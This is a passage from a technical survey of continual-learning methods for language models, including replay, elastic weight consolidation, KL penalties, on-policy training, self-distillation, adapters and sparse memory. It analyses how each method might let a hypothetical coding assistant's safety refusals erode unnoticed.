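Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can speed up the learning of new material when new data are scarce, even though it takes up part of each batch. They gave models with 150 million weights 4 million tokens of maths, code or instruction-following data. Without replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much of this data to reach the same loss. Replay also helped models with 8 billion weights, raising success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by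 2%. The best share of replay differed between subjects, with code tolerating less than maths. Replay stopped helping when three-quarters of the new data had already appeared in pre-training.

A developer could let the model's own forgetting determine the share of old examples in training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) score every candidate passage. For an old passage, the score is the model's current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. For a new passage, it is the current loss minus the loss of a model trained only on the new data, which measures how much is left to learn. The highest-scoring half of all the candidates, old and new, goes into the batch. At the start, the model had forgotten nothing, so it trained almost entirely on new text. By the end of training, the replay share had reached between 19% and 32%.

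The team trained several models on German or legal text. The table shows the German results for three of the larger models. For the two largest, a smaller model chose the passages, which saves computation.

| Model | Replay | Loss on new German text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fixed, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
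| Qwen3.5-9B | On demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B | None | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-30B | Fixed, 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-30B | On demand | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | None | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Fixed, 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | On demand | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

Replay clearly works here, and a smaller share can be enough. For the 9-billion Qwen model, a fixed share of 17% limited the rise in loss to 0.035. It is less clear whether replay on demand is better than a well-chosen fixed share. Replay on demand needs no search for the right share and led to slightly better learning of the German text, but the fixed share preserved more benchmark accuracy in all three models. Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

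The table also shows why developers shouldn't rely on the loss alone. In the Qwen models, replay kept the rise in loss below 0.03, but benchmark accuracy still fell by about 4 to 6 points.

The clearest advantage of replay on demand is that it gives more protection to the kinds of old text the model forgets most easily. Fixed-share replay reduced forgetting across all kinds, but the model still forgot the same kinds most as it did without replay. Replay on demand used the most vulnerable kinds up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the store would suggest.

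### What an update costs

Suppose that a model has trained on 300 billion tokens and its developer wants to add 100 billion more. As Kotha and Liang note, a replay share of ρ multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − ρ). With 5% replay, the update takes

100 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 105 billion tokens.

Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together takes 400 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as updating with 5% replay. Even with 50% replay, an update would take only 200 billion. The saving grows with each update. If 100 billion new tokens arrive every month for ten months, retraining each month uses 8,500 billion tokens in total, while updating with 5% replay uses about 1,050 billion.

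But the replayed sample covers a smaller share of the old data with each update. The first update replays about 5 billion tokens, just under 2% of the old data. By the tenth, the old data have grown to 1,200 billion tokens, and the same amount of replay covers about 0.4% of them. A replay share of 5% is also lower than most of those in the experiments above, so it is probably too low for a change as large as a new language.

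### Whether computation or storage is the limit

The computer scientist Christopher Kanan thinks continual learning research spent years on the wrong problem. In an invited workshop talk, *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting*, he argued that classical research tried to minimise forgetting under unrealistic limits on storage, while today's large models are limited by computation. He made the same case at a seminar in October 2025. According to the seminar's report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, he wants researchers to maximise "retained competence and forward transfer per unit of compute". Forward transfer means using old knowledge to learn new things faster.

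Some arithmetic supports him. At four bytes per token, 300 billion tokens fit on one large hard drive, and Abbes and colleagues kept their replay store on disk with no limit on its size. The older benchmarks look strange by comparison. All 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 take up about 150 megabytes, yet the test described above limited the store to 200 images but let the network go through each task 50 times.

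If Kanan is right, rankings from such benchmarks are weak evidence about which method to use on a large model. DER++'s lead over plain replay shrank from 20 points with 200 stored images to less than 3 with 5,120. A fairer comparison would let every method keep all the old data and use the same amount of computation. Tinne Tuytelaars reported work of this kind at the seminar. Careful choices of initialisation, regularisation and sampling made training twice as fast as retraining on old and new data together, with similar or better performance.

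Kanan's argument is convincing for text that a developer owns or can freely copy, but weaker for users' conversations, where the main obstacle is permission to keep the data. Chen and colleagues list privacy as an unresolved problem for any method that stores raw examples. A compute budget should also include testing. One of the seminar's working groups noted that evaluating an updated model can easily take more compute than fine-tuning it, so a method that needs little compute for training but frequent checks may still need a lot overall.

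### When the old data are unavailable

A developer who builds on someone else's open model usually has the weights but not the training data. The developer can replay similar public text instead, as Thede and colleagues did for the Qwen models with data from the Nemotron family. But a model can lower its loss on substitute text partly by learning that text, rather than by retaining what it already knew. This makes the loss a less reliable measure of forgetting, which may explain why replay on demand did relatively poorly on Qwen's benchmarks. It was weakest at protecting reasoning and mathematics.

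Developers can also generate the old examples. Shin and colleagues described this approach in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* in 2017, and Huang and colleagues proposed "self-synthesized rehearsal" for language models in 2024. A language model already generates text, so a developer can collect its outputs before an update and replay them during training. This avoids storing the original documents, although a model may reproduce passages it has memorised. Generated text also consists mostly of what the model produces readily, so it could easily leave out a rare skill.

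*Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces ALER, a method that searches directly for forgetting. At each step, ALER looks for a few embeddings (the lists of numbers a model receives in place of words) on which the raw scores of the updated model and a frozen copy of the old model differ most. It then trains the updated model to match the copy on these embeddings while it continues to learn the new subject. Xia and colleagues report that ALER consistently balanced learning and retention better than comparison methods on two fine-tuning datasets and six general benchmarks.

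ALER needs no old data, and it concentrates on the worst cases, which should suit behaviour that is rare but important. However, the embeddings it finds may not correspond to any text, so an inspector may be unable to tell what the method is protecting.

### How deployed systems differ from these experiments

The sequences in these experiments are short. Abbes and colleagues went up to five languages, Thede and colleagues added one new subject to each model, and the image tests stopped at 20 tasks. Composer, which updates every five hours, goes through about 1,750 updates a year. Small losses might add up or level off over that many updates, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show which. The new data in the language experiments also came from a fixed collection rather than users who react to the model.

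Most of the experiments also have clear boundaries between tasks, which can make the problem much easier. In the CIFAR-10 test with 200 stored images, plain replay's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 91.2% when the network was told which pair of classes each test image came from. Replay on demand needs a specialist that has already trained on all the new data, which is impossible if the new data are conversations that haven't happened yet. Plain replay and DER can work without boundaries. Buzzega and colleagues showed this with a stream of handwritten digits that gradually rotate as the digits themselves change, though recognising digits is far simpler than anything CodeBot does. With the largest store, both methods reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 19% for no protection and 83% for training on everything together.

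Longer and more realistic tests would not fix gaps in the store. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their method can neither detect nor repair the loss of knowledge that is missing from the replay data. Other forms of replay from a store can protect missing knowledge only if it happens to depend on something in the store. If CodeBot's store holds many Python questions but no requests for malware, CodeBot could stop refusing to write malware without any change in its loss on the stored examples.

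## Experiments on limiting how far the model moves

Replay can protect only what the store covers. Most forms of regularisation need no store, because they restrict changes to the model's weights or outputs instead. This section starts with a system that has no such limit.

### Updating without protection

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) lets a language model learn from notes it writes itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) gave short passages of text to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. For each passage, the model wrote a list of implications, which the team calls a self-edit, and trained a LoRA adapter on it. The updated model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

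The model also learned to write better notes, called self-edits. It wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the team tested them all, and the model was then trained to write the ones that had led to the best answers. After two rounds, it answered 47.0% of questions correctly on new passages, compared with 32.7% for the original model and 33.5% for one trained on the passage alone. Its notes worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1 (46.3%), a much stronger model. In a separate test on visual puzzles, a small Llama model chose the settings for its own training, and 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. That test had only eight puzzles, which the team picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

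In these tests, the model learned each passage or puzzle separately. To see what happens when updates accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on eight passages in turn and retested it on the earlier ones after every update. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed. The decline isn't surprising, since SEAL rewards a self-edit only for answers about the new passage. The test was also very short, as Composer completes eight updates in less than two days on its five-hour cycle.

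SEAL's self-edits are readable text, which helps with auditability. An inspector could see exactly what the model had trained on, though not what else the training had changed. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks every proposed edit against chosen measures of forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down. This small test before each update protects only what the chosen measures cover.

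### Protecting the weights that matter most

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered to an old task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), drawing on evidence that the mammalian brain protects the connections that hold existing knowledge.

The method follows from a standard approximation. Let θ* be the weights at the end of training on the old task. If training has reached a minimum, the slope of the old error there is zero, so for small changes the error rises roughly as

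L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (θ_i − θ_i*)(θ_j − θ_j*),

where H_ij describes how sharply the error curves as weights i and j change together. A model with a billion weights would have a billion billion of these numbers. EWC therefore ignores the interactions between weights and keeps one number for each, F_i, called the Fisher information:

F_i = E[(∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²], measured at θ*.

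This is the average squared effect of a small change in weight i on the log-probability of an answer. The developer estimates it from old examples and can then delete them. Training on the new task minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, gives a fuller account of the theory.

Consider a model with two weights. The old task left both at 0, with F = (10, 0.1), so the first weight matters a hundred times as much as the second. The new task's loss is ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²], which is lowest when both weights are 1. Without a penalty, both weights move to 1, and the old task's loss rises from 0 to ½(10 + 0.1) = 5.05. With λ = 1, setting the slope of the total to zero for each weight gives

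θ₁ = 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09 and θ₂ = 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

The old loss is now only 0.08, and the new loss has fallen from 1 to 0.42. The model has learned more than half of the new task with almost no harm to its performance on the old one. A uniform penalty of the same average strength would move both weights to about 0.17 and do worse on both tasks, with an old loss of 0.14 and a new loss of 0.70.

Experiments on small problems broadly agree with this. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels or rotating the images differently for each task. EWC forgot much less than unprotected training and learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. But EWC does badly on some other problems, such as the CIFAR-10 test described above.

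The more serious weakness for a system like CodeBot is that F depends on what the developer measured. Suppose the second weight is also crucial to refusing malware requests, with a true refusal loss of 5θ₂², but the developer estimated F from Python questions alone. EWC moves the second weight to 0.91, and the refusal loss rises to 4.1, compared with 5 without protection. The developer would not see this in the old-task loss, which is 0.08. If the developer had included refusals in the estimate, F₂ would have been 10.1 and the refusal loss only 0.04. But the new-task loss would have been 0.83 instead of 0.42, because both weights would have been nearly fixed.

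The penalties also add up. Suppose every task gives a weight an importance of 1, and the next task pulls it towards a new value with equal strength. After one old task, the weight moves half of the way to the new value. After nine, it moves a tenth of the way, and after 99, a hundredth. If the developer never relaxes the old penalties, the model will eventually be nearly frozen.

### Limiting changes in outputs

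A developer could restrict changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights, since the weights matter only through their effect on what the model does. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed this for image recognition in *Learning without Forgetting* (2017). Before training, the developer runs the new task's images through the old network and saves its outputs. The developer then trains the network on the new task while keeping its responses to those images close to the saved outputs. This resembles Dark Experience Replay, except that the saved outputs are responses to new images, so the developer doesn't need images from earlier tasks.

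For language models, the usual measure of change in outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers y, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives low probability to answers that P makes likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, suppose CodeBot refused a certain malware request 99% of the time when its developer tested it, and now refuses 80% of the time. The divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

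0.99 · log(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.20) ≈ 0.18.

Swapping P and Q gives a divergence of 0.43, so the order matters. Researchers call it the forward divergence when the old model comes first and the reverse divergence when the new model does.

A KL penalty adds β times the average divergence to the training loss, so a large loss of safety on rare prompts can barely change the penalty. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for malware, and CodeBot goes from refusing 99% of such requests to refusing 1%. The divergence on those prompts is 4.5 nats, which is very large for a choice between two responses, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average. If the training prompts contain no malware requests, it adds nothing. An output penalty therefore has much the same weakness as EWC, but the weakness is easier to fix because the developer can add prompts to the penalty without working out which weights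 matter.

### Training on the model's own answers

Developers can also reduce forgetting by choosing which answers a model trains on. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, often a person or a stronger model. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just generated. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, and it makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

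Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They varied the settings across dozens of training runs to compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. As these models improved at the new task, their scores on older skills hardly changed. The SFT models got worse at older skills as they improved, most sharply when the new task was maths.

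Shenfeld and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that a task often has many correct answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, correct solution A 40% of the time and correct solution B 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the rest in proportion, with 80% A and 20% B. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log 2, or 0.69. If a human expert always writes solution B, SFT also reaches perfect accuracy, but the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. They prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully successful policy, though the proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible policies, and these assumptions generally don't hold for neural networks.

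They also tested whether this distance caused the forgetting. In a small image task where several labels counted as correct, they ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to reduce forgetting mainly because it keeps the model close to where it started, and training on well-chosen answers that the model didn't generate can do the same.

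In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in other models and tasks. The table shows, in percentage points, the change in accuracy on the training task, followed by the average change on other tasks. The answers used for SFT came from a larger Llama model, and the reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common algorithm.

| Model | Task it trained on | SFT | GRPO |
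|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

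SFT learned instruction following better, but it forgot more in every case. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but SFT then could not match its earlier gains, even with more training. The result is more relevant here because the other tasks included two sets of safety questions, but an average over several tasks could hide a large fall in refusals.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO. This made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. One possible reason is that the penalty hardly restrains the model from changing its answers when there is a reward for doing so. In theory, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at the β of 0.05 used in these experiments.

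The source of the answers made much more difference. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but the model forgot little or nothing when it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating answers once per pass also takes less compute than generating them at every step. The result suggests that feedback on an old version of CodeBot becomes riskier to learn from as the model changes. Composer learns from interactions with its current checkpoint, which may be one reason frequent updates have not ruined it, though Cursor has not published a test of this.

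### Whether distance predicts forgetting

A reliable measure of distance would be useful beyond choosing a training method. Barez's proposal to keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the evaluated one depends on such a measure, and KL divergence is an obvious candidate. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the forward KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets, so a developer could monitor forgetting without any old data. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their small image task and 71% in language models.

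Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even when each change was weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC, the curve explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the image task. This counts somewhat against EWC, since training could move the weights a long way without causing forgetting, or move them only a little and still cause it. But the result doesn't directly test EWC as a penalty, because EWC keeps the weights near their old values, where its approximation is most accurate.

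The evidence from Chen and colleagues is less favourable to the KL rule. Across their smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, as the rule predicts, but the two kinds of SFT often broke the pattern. When a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 39 and a 35-point drop on other tasks. SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence of 48 but a smaller drop of 29 points. Each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples, and pooling different tasks may have weakened the correlation. Still, the rule is not precise enough for a safety limit if it can rank two training methods in the wrong order.

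Reinforcement learning does not always forget less than SFT. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with simple bell curves, in which one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model began with a single peak, the equivalent of reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the equivalent of SFT. When it began with two, which is probably closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning forgot less, but this advantage shrank as the new task moved further from what the model already did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to where the samples come from. SFT samples from the target, while reinforcement learning samples from the model, so it has little to learn from if the model almost never produces a good answer.

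These results mostly concern new tasks fairly close to what the model can already do, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The experiments test whether the model keeps its old skills, but not whether what it newly learns is good.

### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks have only examples of good work. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) to make training on such examples on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it generates itself. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The teacher gets a question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes a response, the teacher computes its own probability of producing each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

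This works because a model can often use an example in its context without having been trained on it. On a tool-use test, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher also diverged less from the original model than an SFT-trained model did (0.68 nats compared with 1.26).

When one model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills while SFT lost them as soon as the next task began. SDFT also did better with new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%.

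However, the method needs a capable model. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a model of 3 billion weights, 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also does not easily change a model's general style of response, and some forgetting remains. The experiment again used a short sequence, of three tasks, and the demonstrations came from experts or strong models. CodeBot would need to learn from ordinary user conversations, which Shenfeld and colleagues leave to future work. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers an account of self-distillation and SFT for reasoning tasks, but the theory is still developing.

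The choice of teacher matters for safety. A frozen copy of the original model made training stable but gave worse results, since it could not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. The team chose a moving average of the student's recent weights, which performed best. But a moving average follows the student, so after many updates it no longer ties the model to the checkpoint that passed the safety tests. A frozen teacher would keep the model tied to that checkpoint, but the model would learn less. A developer could combine a moving teacher with a separate penalty for departing from the tested checkpoint on safety prompts, but would need to choose those prompts well.

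### Losing the ability to learn

The methods so far try to preserve stability, but networks can also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, even without restrictions on their training. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), with a fuller account in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs. They measured how well it learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

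In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to inputs and some weights had grown very large. Pulling all the weights slightly towards zero helped, and it helped more when combined with small random changes to the weights, a combination called Shrink and Perturb. The team's own method, continual backpropagation, kept plasticity throughout by regularly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. A new network can learn well partly because its weights are random and varied, and the resets restore some of that variety.

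Later research has proposed other causes of and remedies for loss of plasticity. Some researchers attribute it to changes in the curvature of the error, and others to units that go dormant during reinforcement learning. One remedy, regenerative regularisation, pulls the weights back towards their values before any training. EWC does nearly the opposite, pulling them towards what the network has learned. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tackles both plasticity loss and forgetting by making small changes to useful parts of a network and larger, partly random changes to the rest. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to predicting loss of plasticity, which could eventually let developers anticipate it.

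It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues trained much smaller networks from scratch on thousands of tasks, whereas the language-model experiments in this section involve at most eight updates in a row. A large pre-trained model might have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem for years. But on Composer's schedule, a model would reach 2,000 updates in about 14 months, so a developer should measure how quickly the model learns new material as well as what it forgets.

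The remedies could also create a safety problem. If hardly anyone asks CodeBot for malware, the units that support its refusals may appear idle, and a method that resets little-used units could reset them. EWC only leaves an unmeasured refusal unprotected, whereas a reset could erase it to make room for new learning.

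## Experiments on storing new learning in separate parts

Regularisation limits how much the old weights change, but new and old learning still share them. Architectural approaches store the two in separate parts of the system, so later training can't overwrite earlier skills. But the system then has to pick the right part for each request, and its total size may keep growing.

### From new columns to adapters

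Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced progressive networks in 2016. After a network has learned its first task, the developer freezes it and adds a second network, or column, for the second task. The new column also receives the outputs of the old one's layers, so it can build on what the old column learned. Layer i of column k computes

h_i^(k) = f(W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k,j) h_{i−1}^(j)),

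where h stands for a layer's outputs, f for a simple non-linear function, W for the column's own weights and U for its connections to earlier columns. Training on task k changes only column k's W and U, so column 1 always does exactly as well on the first task as it did when the developer froze it. But ten tasks take ten columns and 45 sets of connections between them, and 100 tasks take 4,950 sets.

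PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik proposed soon afterwards, fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After each task, it clears the weights that matter least, briefly retrains the others and freezes them. The next task can use the frozen weights but can change only the cleared ones. Because the network doesn't grow, it eventually runs out of free weights. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free, ten tasks leave less than 6% of the network for the eleventh.

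Both methods prevent forgetting completely, provided someone tells the system which task it is facing. Knowing the task helps a lot, as it did for plain replay in the CIFAR-10 test, but requests to CodeBot don't come with task labels. A customer's account could determine which part to use, but within one account a router would have to guess the task and choose the part. If the router guesses wrong, CodeBot still has the old skill but doesn't use it, which looks just like forgetting to the user.

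Adapters are the usual way to store new learning separately in language models. With LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of BA is 16, B and A contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 110 megabytes, and adapters for a million users would need 110 terabytes. A large company could easily store that, so storage growth is not the main obstacle.

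The larger problem is that an active adapter affects how the model processes every token. The developer can recover the original model only by switching the adapter off. While the adapter is on, it can disturb old skills, including refusals, and if it keeps learning, it can overwrite what it learned earlier. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Giving each subject its own adapter would reduce the overwriting, but the system would then have to choose which adapter to use.

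### Updating only a few memory slots

A model can also learn to choose among a million tiny parts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a 1.3-billion-weight model in which a memory layer replaces one ordinary layer. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value, which are lists of numbers learned in training. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the 32 keys that match it best and returns a weighted average of their values. It does this four times in parallel, so a token uses at most 128 slots.

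Training every slot that a new text uses still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The team therefore scores each slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that picks out words common in one document but rare elsewhere:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is how often the current batch uses slot i, B is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot gets the lowest possible score. If nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6, and if none do, it is 6.9. Training then changes only the values of the t highest-scoring slots.

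In the main test, models learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases, with t = 500. Their scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. In a second test, the models trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in order, with t = 10,000. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting.

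The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the ordinary model's NaturalQuestions score seems to have started at only about 0.14 out of 1. The comparison also used a different training algorithm for the sparse method than for the other two. This explains at most part of the result, since the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same algorithm. A more important limit is that both tests concern facts. Lin and colleagues note that looking up documents already works well for facts, and they leave skills such as coding to future work.

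Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, rebuilt the method at the University of Michigan with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights. They replaced three layers of the finished model with new memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the memory on general instructions to restore its abilities. With sparse updates, the model then learned new facts within a few hundred steps and kept its other skills better than with full fine-tuning. This modestly supports the original result, but the paper reports its results only in charts, doesn't compare the method with LoRA and describes its set-up inconsistently. It shows that developers can add memory layers to an existing model, though they would have to repeat all its safety tests afterwards.

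The choice of background text determines what sparse fine-tuning protects. When Lin and colleagues counted slot use on the new trivia questions instead of on general text, the model forgot more. Suppose a few slots help CodeBot refuse malware requests, and no background batch contains such a request. Those slots get the highest possible logarithm, so if a new lesson uses them, they will be among the first to change. Adding one batch of malware requests to the background barely helps, because it lowers the logarithm only from 6.9 to 6.2. The developer would have to add hundreds of such batches or forbid changes to those slots.

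If each of the 1,824 passages changed 10,000 slots, the pool of one million slots received about 18 million changes, or 18 per slot on average, so later lessons had to reuse slots that earlier lessons had changed. The model forgot little despite this, but an inspector can't assume that each slot belongs to only one lesson.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, separate parts by how fast they learn. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, attention responds to every new token, while the weights never change after training. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person remembers the distant past and the last few moments but can't form new long-term memories. The proposed remedy is a chain of blocks that update at various speeds between these extremes. Block ℓ adds up its corrections over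 C_ℓ tokens and then applies them all at once:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η_t g_t, summed over the last C_ℓ tokens,

where θ_ℓ stands for the block's weights, g_t for the gradient from token t and η_t for the step size. With three blocks and intervals of 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens changes the first block 256 times, the second 16 times and the third once. The fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly. A slower block may still hold what the fast one has lost, and training can pass it back by changing the values from which the fast block starts.

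The team's model, HOPE, combines this chain with a set of small memories that learn as the model processes text. An ordinary Transformer uses fixed weights to turn each token into a key and a value, but in HOPE the components that do this adapt to the text, as do those that set how fast the memories learn and forget. Each memory also generates its own training target from its current state, so what it has already learned affects what it learns next.

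In three of the forgetting tests, the model had to learn to classify text into new categories without losing old ones. The texts were customer requests, banking questions and encyclopedia entries. The HOPE version had the best accuracy on all three, ahead of other continual learning methods and in-context learning. The team also reported promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts. These are standard research benchmarks, and they are far more orderly than the requests a deployed assistant receives.

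Behrouz and colleagues do not claim to have solved forgetting in general, and as of December 2026 no one seems to have independently replicated their forgetting tests. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying memories to images, but it uses simpler linear memories, so it is better described as a related design than a replication.

HOPE also learns less persistently than its description might suggest. According to the paper, when a model updates itself while reading, what it learns is normally lost once the text is gone, so this is a form of in-context learning. In one version of the chain, blocks reset to a starting state when their context ends. To learn persistently, the slower blocks would have to keep their changes after release, and those changes would need testing like any others.

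The loop that protects knowledge could also make it harder to delete. Suppose a user pastes a password into a CodeBot built this way, and the developer resets the fast block to remove it. If a slower block has also learned the password, the reset will not fully remove it, and the fast block may learn it again. The developer would have to clear every block that had updated since the user pasted the password.

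### Leaving the weights alone

Text memory keeps new learning entirely separate from the model's weights, which stay unchanged. This raises the question of how much a model gains from its own notes.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this with five AI agents that do small machine-learning projects, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. There were nine families of tasks, each with a stream of three to five related tasks and usually 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from task to task, while another started each task afresh. To measure how quickly an agent found good solutions, the team averaged its best score so far over the whole time budget B:

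U = (1/B) ∫₀^B (best score by time t) dt.

The table shows how much better the copies with experience did, in points on a scale of 100.

| Agent | Speed of search (U) | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. The agents with experience were 24 points ahead on average a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but their lead shrank to 1.2 points by the deadline. Most of the advantage came from producing a working solution sooner. Once the team controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, experience no longer made any agent faster. Finding good solutions sooner would still be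 valuable to a business that pays for agents by the hour.

The smaller gains are uncertain because most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, the speed gain varied by up to 7 points. The streams were also too short to show what happens after notes accumulate for months.

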